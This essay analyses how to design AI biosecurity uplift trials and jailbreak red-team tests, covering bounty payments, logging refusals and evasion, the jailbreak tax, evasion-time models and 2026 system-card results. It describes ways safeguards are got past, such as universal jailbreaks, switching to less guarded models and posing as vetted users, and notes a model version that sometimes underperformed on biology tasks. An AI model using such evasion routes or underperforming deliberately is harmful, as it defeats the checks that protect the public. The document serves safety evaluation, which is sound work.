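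Their main design allows repeated submissions without a penalty for wrong answers. Showing red teamers the correct answers would largely solve the problem of jailbreakers who can't judge the biology, but would also spread the dangerous information to more people. Having a biologist check the answers is a reasonable compromise if the aim is to find weaknesses. An uplift trial with novices doesn't need a rule penalizing wrong answers, because someone who relies on one will probably fail the task.

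Cunningham and colleagues report that sample questions and their marking schemes improved red teamers' submissions. Organisers should not give this material to participants who represent amateurs, because it could give them help that no amateur would have.

### Paying by the hour and paying for success

Payment affects how hard people try and who signs up. Suppose a universal jailbreak earns $15,000 and looking for one takes 40 hours. An expert with a 20% chance of winning would earn $3,000 on average, or $75 an hour. A novice with a 0.5% chance would average $75 in total, or less than $2 an hour. A prize will therefore attract experts and put off novices who know their chances.

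An hourly wage of $25 would pay a novice and an expert red teamer $1,000 each for 40 hours of work. Hourly pay keeps novices in the trial and makes it easier to plan for a fixed number of hours, though it doesn't reward persistence.

Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first programme, an average of about $20 for each estimated hour of work. But participants submitted only 113 reports, so at least 70 of the 183 active participants submitted none and earned at most $50, for answering a survey about their hours. People who expect to go unpaid may stop early.

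Clymer and colleagues pay their contractors a flat wage plus a bonus that depends on how much they get out of the model, but pay people in the bounty programme only for success. The contractors' arrangement suits trial participants better. Gray Swan's competition also had a useful idea in its separate prize for beginners who broke a model for the first time.

Bonus conditions also affect what people look for. Sharma and colleagues paid for answers with half the detail of an unrestricted model's, and they acknowledge that red teamers might have found more powerful attacks if they had had a reason to continue. In later programmes, Cunningham and colleagues paid 5% more for each additional answer that reached 75% of the detail. They also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for attacks that worked on fewer questions.

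Paying mainly for universal jailbreaks undervalues those that work on only some questions. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's first programme had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because a partial one would still show worrying gaps. His objection is stronger for an uplift trial. If a task depends on three difficult steps, a jailbreak that works for those three may be all a participant needs. The bonus should therefore depend on answers that help with the task, even if the jailbreak would fail on other questions.

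Prizes have risen since Anthropic's first programme. In 2026, OpenAI doubled the top reward in its biology programme to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. OpenAI requires participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and may pay smaller amounts for partial findings. Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's (2026) *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Larger prizes probably attract more skilled people who work for longer. If a newer model survives a $50,000 programme, that is better evidence of strong safeguards than surviving a $15,000 one. If red teamers break it, the cause may be the larger prize rather than weaker safeguards.

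### How far experts overstate the threat from novices

Developers can reasonably object that expert results exaggerate what a lone novice would achieve. Experts have experience, time, money and often feedback from a grader. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged during the public challenge, but with a real product it could have responded to attacks. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf".

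The objection is right about success rates, because putting an expert success rate into the formula for the protective effect would assume that every attacker is an expert.

But the objection applies only if the novice works alone. AISI's expert times better indicate how soon somebody might find a jailbreak than how long each attacker would take. Once an expert has found one, the important question is whether a novice can use it.

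Whether to use novices or expert red teamers depends on the jailbreak. In Anthropic's public challenge, the borderline-universal jailbreak worked on the last question only because the red teamer had fed in parts of the answer, and several other questions needed substantial changes to the method. A novice who didn't know the answer couldn't have done the same, but a fully universal jailbreak doesn't require that knowledge.

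Organisers can test this directly by giving an expert's jailbreak to a small group of novices, under the same precautions as any other work with hazardous questions. Suppose that 18 out of 20 novices get useful answers with it. The expert result then applies to any novice who can obtain the jailbreak, and the developer needs to know how quickly it could detect and fix the weakness. If only two of the 20 succeed, the objection is mostly correct for that jailbreak, although someone may later make it easier to use. (These numbers are invented.)

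Whom to recruit depends on how the attacker would get a jailbreak. A trial of attackers who work alone needs enough novices to include the occasional one with unusual skill. If attackers can copy jailbreaks from others, the developer also needs experts to look for jailbreaks worth copying, because even a large group of novices may not find one.

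## Recording what participants did when the model refused

A trial tests a safeguard only if participants run into it, whether they are novices or expert red teamers. Participants who never ask for anything the model refuses may have the same success rate as those who get past every refusal, but only the second result shows a developer that the safeguard failed.

In the four invented trials below, 100 people used a safeguarded model.

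| Number of participants who | Trial A | Trial B | Trial C | Trial D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met a refusal | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tried again after it | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Got past it | 0 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Got the help they wanted | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

The organisers of trials A and B could both report that 90% of participants got the help they wanted despite the safeguards. But in trial A, the safeguards affected only ten people and stopped all of them. Either the filters missed dangerous requests from the others, or the task wasn't dangerous. In trial B, the safeguards affected everyone but stopped hardly anyone.

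Trial D is much better evidence of strong safeguards than trial C, although both look like successes. In trial D, all 100 people tried again after a refusal and only ten succeeded. In trial C, 90 people gave up at the first refusal and everyone who persisted got through, so a more persistent group might have had little difficulty.

### What to log

A sensible unit for the log is the request, meaning one thing a participant wants to find out, however many messages it takes. A request begins when the participant first asks and ends when they either find an answer they will use or stop looking. Counting messages would give the most weight to the participants who argue with the model the longest.

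| What to log | How to record it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Count outright refusals, blocked answers and weakened answers separately | Nobody can tell whether participants triggered the safeguards |
| Attempts after each refusal | Count the later messages that ask for the same thing | Giving up at once looks the same as failing after 30 tries |
| Evasion time | Measure from the first refusal to a usable answer or to giving up, including time outside the chat | A safeguard that costs people hours looks the same as one that costs them seconds |
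| Switches of model | Note which model refused, which one the participant tried next and which one answered | One permissive model makes every model's safeguards look weak |
| Abandoned requests | Note whether the participant dropped the question or answered it from another source | The safeguards' successes go uncounted |
| Quality of the final answer | Have a grader who doesn't know the arm compare it with the unrestricted model's answer | A useless answer counts as a successful jailbreak |

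Suppose a participant asks a question at 10:05 and the model refuses. She rewords it four times, spends 20 minutes reading about the model online and tries twice more, without success. At 10:40 she asks a second model, which answers. A grader gives this answer 3 out of 10, compared with 8 for the unrestricted model's answer to the same question. The log should show one request, seven refusals, 35 minutes of evasion time, one switch of model and both scores. If the organisers recorded only that she got an answer, they would conclude that the safeguards had no effect.

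No single source records all of this. A participant who receives a weakened answer may not notice, so the developer has to supply a record of the requests its classifiers flagged. The developer's servers won't show the 20 minutes she spent reading, so the trial also needs browser records or a recording of her screen. Such records are practical even in a long trial. Active Site recorded chat logs and search history throughout its 39 laboratory sessions, according to a diagram caption reproduced in *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on two recent trials.

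Organisers also need to ask participants why they stopped trying after a refusal, because they can't tell from a log whether someone believed the refusal was final or had lost interest. A short question at regular intervals would be enough. It might remind participants that they are allowed to challenge refusals, so organisers should tell everyone this at the start and ask the question in every arm that uses a model.

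With thousands of conversations, organisers will probably use software to find the refusals. When refusals are rare, even a low rate of false flags can make most of the flags wrong. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 messages are refusals, and that the software catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other messages. It will flag 180 real refusals and 490 other messages, so nearly three-quarters of its flags will be wrong. People should therefore check a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged messages. The organisers should publish the error rates but restrict access to the logs, because the logs will contain any jailbreaks that worked and the dangerous answers they produced.

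### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

The written-task trial by Zhang and colleagues shows why these records matter. Scale AI, a company that provides data and testing for AI models, ran it with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers. The 57 participants were novices in biology. Ten, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several AI models. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each usually did one coding task in one arm.

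The time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for most of the multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for a long virology task. Participants earned $28 an hour, or $50 for the coding tasks, and most participants on the written tasks had no performance incentive.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to just over 17% with them. This is a large gain, a little more than threefold. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with the models, a figure that is easy to misread as the ratio of accuracies.

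The trial is also widely cited for its finding about safeguards. In their results, Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants with models gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". Giving no indication of difficulty isn't the same as reporting little or none, but their abstract says most participants reported little difficulty. In a post about the trial, Scale AI describes nearly 90% as "indicating no meaningful barriers", and *From Protocol to Pipette* describes them as having reported no difficulty.

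The 89.6% figure comes from short reflections that participants wrote after each task. A language model coded these texts without being told which arm they came from. It applied the code "Jailbreak difficulty" when participants described struggling with refusals or safety filters. In the group with models, 10.4% of participants received this code, leaving 89.6% who did not.

The suggested prompts for the reflections covered where participants had felt blocked and when the model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but not whether it had refused anything. Someone who had spent an hour trying to get past the safeguards would probably have mentioned it, so the low figure is some evidence that this was rare. But someone who switched models after one refusal had little reason to write about it, and neither did someone who never met a refusal.

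#### A refusal code that appeared without any models

Another code, "LLM refusal" (LLM stands for large language model), gives more reason for caution. It appeared for 24.7% of the group with models and 22.1% of the control group, who had no models to refuse them. A comparison of individual responses, adjusted for differences between people and questions, also found no significant difference between the arms.

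The published codebook defines 21 codes, and this one isn't among them, so its meaning is unclear. The software may have applied it when participants mentioned having to work without a model, which their prompts invited them to do. Some of the control group may have cheated, but that seems unlikely to explain a rate so close to the other group's. Whatever the reason, the code can't be a reliable measure of how often models refused. The "Jailbreak difficulty" code may still be accurate, but the same automated process produced both, and the published results don't show how often that process made mistakes.

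The percentages also don't fit the number of participants. No whole number of people out of 57 or fewer comes to 24.7%. All the published shares for the group with models fit a total of 77, and all those for the control group fit a total of 68, which makes 145 records. Perhaps there is one record for each set of questions a person worked on. If each of the 47 programmers contributed one record, the other 98 came from ten people. The 10.4% would then be eight records out of 77, which might come from eight people or only a few.

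#### Whether participants met the safeguards

Most of the questions came from tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skill, and models may have classified many of them as harmless. *Novice Uplift?*, a personal blog post written with help from AI models, argues that only the long virology task was likely to trigger safeguards, so the lack of friction elsewhere was unsurprising. The post carries little authority, but its argument is good. It does go too far, because Zhang and colleagues mention that models also refused on other tests.

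Zhang and colleagues' clearest evidence of refusals comes from the virology task. When they ran four models on it without human users, two refused most or all of the prompts. Virology was also the only set of tasks on which participants with models did no better than the control group. They scored 53% and the control group scored 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because all the participants received a key scientific paper, which left the models with less to add. That is plausible, but refusals may also have held participants back, in which case the safeguards worked on the task where they mattered most. Recording how many refusals each participant received would help to separate the two explanations.

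Participants' choice of models also affected how many refusals they met. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under a stricter safety designation, became available halfway through the trial, and only 11% of participants used it. A third of all messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Novice Uplift?* also criticizes the trial for not tracking whether participants changed models after a refusal.

The organisers may already have the data to answer most of these questions. Their platform logged every query except those to Gemini Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports and that participants used on 37.5% of the tasks. They published each model's share of the messages but based their claim about safeguards on the reflections. If the platform also kept the models' replies, a count of refusals by model and task would be far more informative than the 89.6%. The count would leave out Deep Research,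 and the reports participants handed in might not show its refusals, because a refused request might not have produced a report.

Zhang and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly to these criticisms. The conference version of their paper repeats the figure in the same words, and Scale AI's post doesn't address the objections.

#### What the 89.6% can support

The reflections are fair evidence that struggles with safeguards didn't dominate most participants' experience of these tasks. The accuracy scores, which don't depend on the coding, are better evidence that safeguards left room for substantial help.

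Neither result shows that participants could get past refusals, because nobody has shown how many of them needed to. Zhang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use of models in biology. Supporting that conclusion would require dangerous requests, a record of what happened to each one, and a comparison arm with an unrestricted model.

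The result also can't be applied to people who are new to AI, because some participants had experience evaluating models and writing prompts. Zhang and colleagues say their novices included expert red teamers. If these experienced participants got round a refusal in seconds, they may not have thought it worth mentioning.

### When a jailbroken answer is worse

A complete record of refusals and attempts still doesn't show whether the model's answers were good, and participants can't reliably judge this themselves. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, participants who had access to models and said they were 100% confident scored only about 45% on average. A participant misled by a wrong answer would also have had no reason to complain about safeguards, so they would have counted towards the 89.6%.

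Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, devised a way to measure the loss of quality without using dangerous questions. They took mathematics and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them, for instance by training the models to treat the subject as forbidden. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the original, willing versions. If the original model answers a share B of the questions correctly, and a share J of the jailbroken model's answers are correct, the jailbreak tax is

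jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

The calculation excludes questions that the model still refuses, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from how often a jailbreak gets one. Nikolić and colleagues found that some jailbreaks hardly reduced accuracy, while others that worked about as often reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%.

Suppose that the original model answers 90% of questions correctly. A jailbreak gets an answer to 95% of them, but only 54% of those answers are right. The tax is 40%, and the attacker gets correct answers to about 51% of all the questions. Someone who recorded only whether the model refused would report that the jailbreak worked 95% of the time. (This example is invented.)

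The tax seems to be smaller for more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7% on average and 2% under one automated attack. The loss was greater on questions that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across the models on the set that needed the most and 12.0% on the set that needed the least.

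Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model much worse. That is sensible for a developer defending its safeguards, but a trial's designer should still measure the loss in capability, because these results don't show how large it would be for novices. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of putting the questions and kept the best score. No single way was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks, so a novice who uses only one would probably lose more. The questions were also multiple-choice, so a model can still get some right by guessing, and the drop in score understates the loss. In the Constitutional Classifiers++ tests, the milder of the two jailbreaks lowered the model's score by about a third, but lowered the part of the score above chance by roughly half.

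Small losses can also add up over a long task. Suppose a willing model gets each answer right 95% of the time, which gives it a 60% chance of getting ten right in a row. If jailbreaking lowers the accuracy of each answer by 7.7%, to about 88%, that chance falls to 27%. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them, so a careful participant would do better. But in a preliminary test on a task in which the model worked as an agent, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% with a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing.

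The trial's main result, the protective effect, is 1 − eq in the earlier formula, where e is the share of participants who get past the safeguards and q is the share of the full uplift they then gain. If e is 60% and q is only 50%, because jailbroken answers are worse, the protective effect is 70%. A researcher who counts only how many participants got past the safeguards implicitly sets q to 1 and reports 40%, which understates the protection. If q is 92%, the true effect is 45%, so the reported 40% is nearly right.

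Scoring only refusals can also err in the opposite direction, making a model appear safer than it is. This happens when the model refuses once and then answers, but the researcher looks only at the first reply to each request. Logging later attempts and the final answer avoids both mistakes.

### Warning signs in a published trial

Any of the signs below should lower a reader's confidence in a trial's claims about safeguards, though none proves them false. The first is the most serious, because without some evidence of refusals there is no reason to think the safeguards affected anything. Researchers can fix most of the others by publishing more of their data.

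| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The report gives success rates but no count of refusals | Participants may never have triggered the safeguards |
| Participants met refusals, but nobody recorded whether they tried again | A low success rate may reflect participants who gave up rather than strong safeguards |
| A claim that safeguards were easy to pass rests on participants not mentioning them | The researchers may have counted silence as success |
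| A measure of refusals gives similar results for people who had no model | The measure is picking up something else |
| The percentages don't fit the number of participants | The researchers counted something other than people, and a few participants may dominate the result |
| The tasks are ordinary science questions | The result may not apply to requests that the safeguards are meant to block |
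| Participants had several models and the report doesn't show which ones refused | The least guarded model may explain the result |
| The "novices" include people who test AI models for a living | The safeguards may look weaker than they would against people new to AI |
| Any answer counts as a successful jailbreak | The safeguards may look weaker than they are, because some answers will be wrong or useless |
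| The abstract or press coverage makes a stronger claim than the results section | Readers should rely on the results and on how the researchers produced them |

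## Combining an unrestricted trial with a separate safeguard test

Organisers don't have to record refusals if they use a two-part design, in which the trial has no safeguarded arm and red teamers separately measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Combining the two results gives an estimate of how novices would have done with the safeguarded model.

The most detailed published calculation is the "uplift model" in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. In this model, safeguards delay attackers because jailbreaking takes time, and some attackers give up before finishing their projects.

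### The requests and the cost of evasion

To start the safeguard test, experts on the threat write harmful requests for each stage of the route to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would make them. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see these requests, since it might otherwise tune the filters to them. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to red teamers, the developer can substitute safer ones. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards just as thoroughly on the substitutes.

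The uplift trial can improve this list of requests. Its logs from participants with an unrestricted model record what novices ask, how often and in what order, which is better evidence than an expert's guess. Clymer and colleagues mention uplift studies as a source for the requests, so it makes sense to run the trial first.

Red teamers then try to get the requests answered, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer). The developer combines the red teamers' curves, which plot requests fulfilled against hours spent, and extrapolates from them to estimate E(r), the time a person would need to evade the safeguards for r requests. E(r) is a distribution because this time varies from person to person.

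Extending the curves is risky. Suppose a red teamer works for 20 hours without success, then finds a universal jailbreak and gets all 30 test requests answered in the next hour. Getting 300 requests answered would take about 30 hours in total, because the search happens only once. Scaling up the first 21 hours in proportion would give an estimate of 210 hours. The developer therefore needs to know whether red teamers found a universal jailbreak or worked through the requests one at a time.

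### The time attackers need and the time they will give

The uplift trial supplies what Clymer and colleagues call time-cost curves, which give the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. The curve p_none(t) is for attackers without the model, and p_pre(t) is for attackers with the unrestricted model. They correspond to pC and pU, the success rates of the internet-only and unrestricted arms, but cover every possible deadline instead of one.

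Few trials can provide whole curves. A trial with a single deadline gives one point on each curve, and a one-day task reveals little about a three-month project. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, experts estimate p_none(t) themselves and use the results of capability tests to estimate p_pre(t). The organisers of a long trial could replace some of these estimates with data by recording when each participant completed each step.

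The last two inputs are estimates of Q, the number of requests a novice makes per day when the model answers freely, and of the distribution of how long attackers are willing to try before giving up.

The evasion time enters through this equation, in which p_post is the time-cost curve for attackers who face the safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

On the right-hand side, an attacker with the unrestricted model has made r requests in r/Q days and has some chance of success. On the left, an attacker who faces safeguards has made the same r requests and has the same chance, but took E(r) days longer. The safeguards therefore shift the curve to later times. The shift is constant if one jailbreak works for every request, and it grows with each request if every request needs its own.

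In a hypothetical attack that takes 300 requests, an attacker who makes 10 a day needs 30 days with an unrestricted model. The attacker can spend 5 hours a day on evading safeguards and does no other work on those days. A universal jailbreak that takes 20 hours to develop therefore adds 4 days. If each request instead takes an hour of evasion, the 300 hours add 60 days.

Suppose also that how long attackers persist follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so the share still working after t days is exp(−t/60). Only attackers who complete all 300 requests succeed.

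| | Evasion time | Days to finish | Attackers who finish | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | None | 30 | 61% | – |
| One universal jailbreak | 20 hours | 34 | 57% | 6% |
| A new jailbreak for every request | 300 hours | 90 | 22% | 63% |

Twenty hours is longer than AISI's experts needed to jailbreak any model for which AISI has published a time, but it hardly matters to someone prepared to work for months.

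The reductions depend on attackers' persistence as much as on the safeguards. If every attacker would work for exactly 60 days, the universal jailbreak would leave everyone enough time to finish, but a delay of an hour per request would stop them all. If half would work for 20 days and half for 100, neither delay would matter, because the first half would fail even with an unrestricted model and the second half would finish regardless. The mean is 60 days in both cases, so an expert's estimate of the mean alone is not enough to predict the reductions.

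Average evasion times can mislead in the same way. Suppose half the attackers get a ready-made jailbreak at once and the other half need 120 days to evade the safeguards. The average is 60 days, as in the last row of the table, but the number who finish falls by 43% instead of the 63% in that row. The calculation therefore has to use the whole distribution of E(r).

### From delays to the protective effect

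Clymer and colleagues then convert success rates into expected damage per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers invest. The developer calculates R with p_post, calculates it again with p_none, and subtracts the second result from the first to get the risk that the safeguarded model adds. (For the second calculation, the equation in the paper contains p_pre, but the paper's own definitions call for p_none.)

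Hardly anyone could estimate a or D with confidence. Fortunately, the protective effect doesn't require them. Written in terms of risk, it is

protective effect = 1 − (R_post − R_none) / (R_pre − R_none)

and both a and D cancel, provided that the safeguards don't change how many people make an attempt or how much damage a success does.

Suppose that the same attack would take 150 days without the model. About 8% of attackers would then finish with the internet alone. The protective effect is 7% if they have a universal jailbreak and 73% if every request takes an hour. At two hours per request, evasion takes 120 days, which is exactly the time the model saves, so the effect is 100%. With even slower evasion, the formula gives more than 100%, because it assumes that attackers keep using the model when they would be quicker without it. Most real attackers would presumably notice, so a developer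 should not claim more than 100%. (These figures are illustrative too.)

### Bans and patches

Clymer and colleagues add time to a red teamer's score instead of banning the account, because bans interrupt the work and make results erratic. A separate red team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts estimate the time for methods that would be illegal to try. The developer has to repeat this test only when the identity checks change.

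If regaining access takes 10 hours and the attacker in the example loses six accounts over the 300 requests, bans add 60 hours, or 12 days. For an attacker with the universal jailbreak, the total evasion time rises from 4 days to 16, and the number of attackers who finish falls by 23% instead of 6%.

Hours are an awkward measure of the effect of a ban, however. Getting a new account may take two hours of work but three weeks of waiting, during which the attacker can do something else. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer also reports the worst offenders to the authorities, and the fear of arrest can't be measured in hours.

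The team that tests identity checks should also look for ways to get around the safeguards without a jailbreak. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it gives some manually vetted users access to models whose output its classifiers don't restrict. An attacker might try to pass as one of these users.

Safeguards can also become stricter for particular users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A user's hundredth request may then take longer to get answered than the first, even if it is no more dangerous. A red team that uses a fresh account for each request would miss this.

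A red teamer with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole list of requests in an afternoon, before the developer's next daily safeguard update. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day, so they would face many updates. Clymer and colleagues therefore update the safeguards during the test every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Three is their estimate of the most requests an attacker could make use of in a day.

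In the illustrative case, the number would be 10. If each jailbreak takes 20 hours to find, the effect of patching depends on how long each one lasts:

| How long each jailbreak works | Jailbreaks needed | Evasion time | Reduction in attackers who finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 1 | 4 days | 6% |
| 10 days of use | 3 | 12 days | 18% |
| 1 day of use | 30 | 120 days | 86% |

The 86% reduction holds only if every new jailbreak takes as long to find as the first. If the attacker can repair a blocked jailbreak in 2 hours, the 30 jailbreaks take 78 hours in total, and the reduction is only 23%. Red teams should therefore measure the time to repair a jailbreak as well as the time to find one.

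Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, took five days of work to adapt its jailbreak from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. The jailbreak made a protected model exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. This is a single case and concerns cybersecurity, but it suggests that repairing a jailbreak after a safeguard update can take even professionals a good deal of time.

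When red teamers rarely find jailbreaks, patching hardly gets tested. Clymer and colleagues propose making several variants of each jailbreak found and giving each variant to a different red teamer. This gives a more reliable estimate of how long a jailbreak survives. When the developer estimates how often people find jailbreaks, it should count all variants of a jailbreak as one discovery.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate the publication of a universal jailbreak that suddenly stops the safeguards from working. In their example, the risk takes three months to reach the developer's limit, because attackers still need a long time to finish their projects, so a developer that responds within a month would be in time. They acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't suit harms that an attacker can cause quickly or with only a few requests.

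### Assumptions that a safeguarded arm could check

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They acknowledge that some are false but say developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. I think this is hard to do, because several plausible errors make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

The calculation assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unrestricted model. But after a refusal, people rephrase the question, skip it or look elsewhere. Suppose the attacker who needs an hour of evasion per request can find a third of the answers online in half an hour each. The delay then falls from 60 days to 50, and the reduction in the number of attackers who finish falls from 63% to 57%. A safeguarded arm would test this assumption well, because participants would decide for themselves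 when to stop trying to get past a refusal.

Adding the evasion time to the task time also assumes that the attacker can't do both at once. Laboratory work involves a lot of waiting, and someone whose cells need two days to grow can spend those days on jailbreaking. If all the other work in the example could be done during the 60 days of evasion, the attack would take 60 days instead of 90, and the reduction would be 39%. A safeguarded arm would show this overlap only if the trial included realistic waiting times, which a written task doesn't.

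A request counts as fulfilled when the answer scores high enough, and the calculation then treats a jailbroken answer as equal to an unrestricted one. The score partly accounts for poorer answers, but red teamers reach the required score with feedback from a grader, which a novice would lack. In a trial arm with safeguards, participants who rely on bad answers fail the task, so the result reflects the loss of quality.

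Refusals might also discourage people. The calculation assumes that refusals don't change how much time attackers are willing to invest. If 30% of attackers quit at the first refusal and the rest find the 20-hour universal jailbreak, about 35% fewer finish, compared with 6% fewer when nobody is discouraged. Ignoring discouragement therefore understates how much safeguards reduce the number of attackers who finish. A safeguarded arm would show some of this effect, but participants may be harder to discourage than real attackers because they are paid to stay, or easier because they have less at stake.

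The calculation assumes that attackers spend only time, but real attackers also risk money and arrest. A safeguarded arm wouldn't test this assumption, because its participants have permission to jailbreak the model and nobody will report them to the police. It also wouldn't test whether attempts are independent, because its participants work apart, while real attackers can share a jailbreak. And it couldn't show whether safeguards deter people from trying.

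A designer who relies on the calculation could still test it with a small safeguarded arm, publishing the predicted success rate before the arm starts and then comparing it with the result. If the calculation predicted 20% and 6 out of 30 people succeeded, the result would match the prediction, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 39%. An arm of that size would therefore reveal only large errors, such as a prediction of 20% when the true rate is 60%.

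### How 2026 system cards divide the work

Developers already separate uplift trials from safeguard tests in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Human uplift trials are still uncommon. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, it listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, gives the most detail. Its biology and chemistry trials measured what the model could do without safeguards, while its jailbreaking tests measured the safeguards against cyberattacks.

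| Exercise | People or effort | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on catastrophic biological scenarios | Five teams of three | Earlier version that doesn't refuse |
| Trial on novel chemical agents | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Earlier version that doesn't refuse |
| Planning exercise on protecting crops | Six biologists, each with an AI expert, for 16 hours | Final Mythos 5 |
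| Public cyber bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| Private cyber bounty | 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 |
| AISI's cyber tests | A few hours, then about two more days | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards |
| 10a Labs' attempt to get ransomware | About 20 hours | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |

In these uplift trials, each biology team had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, and the chemists all had PhDs. The biology teams rated their own uplift as moderate to high at most stages, but all their plans had critical gaps when examined closely.

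Anthropic says that the model gave the chemists significant uplift over the group with only the internet, but that control group was very small, at three people. If the outcome had been pass or fail, the difference would have reached the usual threshold of statistical significance only if all three had failed and at least six of the seven chemists with the model had passed. Anthropic used graded scores, which carry more information, but the comparison is still fragile.

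The crop exercise comes closest to giving a time-cost curve. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, while the two-person teams wrote them in 16 hours. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. But every team used Mythos 5, so the time without AI is only an expert guess.

The two trials on weapons used an earlier version of Mythos 5 with its training against harmful requests removed. Anthropic didn't compare this version directly with the final model, but expected their abilities in this area to be broadly similar. It also found that the earlier version still tended to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though it doubts that this affected its conclusions much. In the two-part design, such leftover refusals would lower p_pre, so the trial would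 understate the uplift that the safeguards have to remove.

#### What the cyber tests found

The public bounty produced no universal jailbreak. Two jailbreaks worked on single tasks, both among the simpler ones with legitimate uses. The private bounty produced no jailbreaks, and Anthropic continued it with hourly pay, partly to keep participants engaged. Anthropic lists several reasons for caution, including that participants couldn't run highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifiers had blocked them, though real attackers might be able to do both.

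AISI's red teamers got further, needing only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack in which the model used tools, but not reliably to the end of long tasks. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that these times don't measure how strong the safeguards are compared with others, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

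Trajectory Labs also spent about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026. The company found no universal jailbreak, though it had some success with single answers.

Anthropic expects its cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. Suppose biology safeguards were equally strong and a universal jailbreak took 40 hours to find. At 5 hours a day, finding one would add 8 days to the attacker's project, and about 12% fewer attackers would finish, under the same assumption about persistence as before. If this delay were the safeguards' only effect, they would offer little protection against a patient attacker. Most of the protection would have to come from bans and from fixing jailbreaks quickly, which Anthropic says it would do if a universal jailbreak became public.

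Fable 5 also complicates the calculation because it doesn't always refuse. When its newer classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An attacker who fails to evade those classifiers can therefore still get help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards block the request. For such requests, the developer needs another time-cost curve for attackers using Opus 4.8, because p_none would understate what they can do. Anthropic also split its next release into two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

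These results cannot be used in Clymer and colleagues' equation because the trials concern biology and chemistry, while the evasion times concern cyberattacks. The trials also report ratings of uplift, not the share of people who succeed within a given time. A developer that measured both uplift and evasion time for the same kind of harm would still have to estimate how long attackers persist.

#### OpenAI's jailbreak tests

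OpenAI measures resistance to jailbreaks in attempts instead of hours. For GPT-6 Astra, it used a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity that other AI models had written to defeat earlier versions of GPT. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so they test whether the model resists unfamiliar attacks.

Other tests used attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI reports how often the model withstands a given number of attempts, counting a single unsafe answer as failure. This rate falls as the number of attempts grows, much as the share of participants who are still blocked falls over time.

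Like Astra's refusal rate, this curve can be converted into hours only with an estimate of how long each attempt takes. For example, if each attempt took 10 minutes and had an independent 1% chance of getting an unsafe answer, about 63% of attackers would get one within 17 hours.

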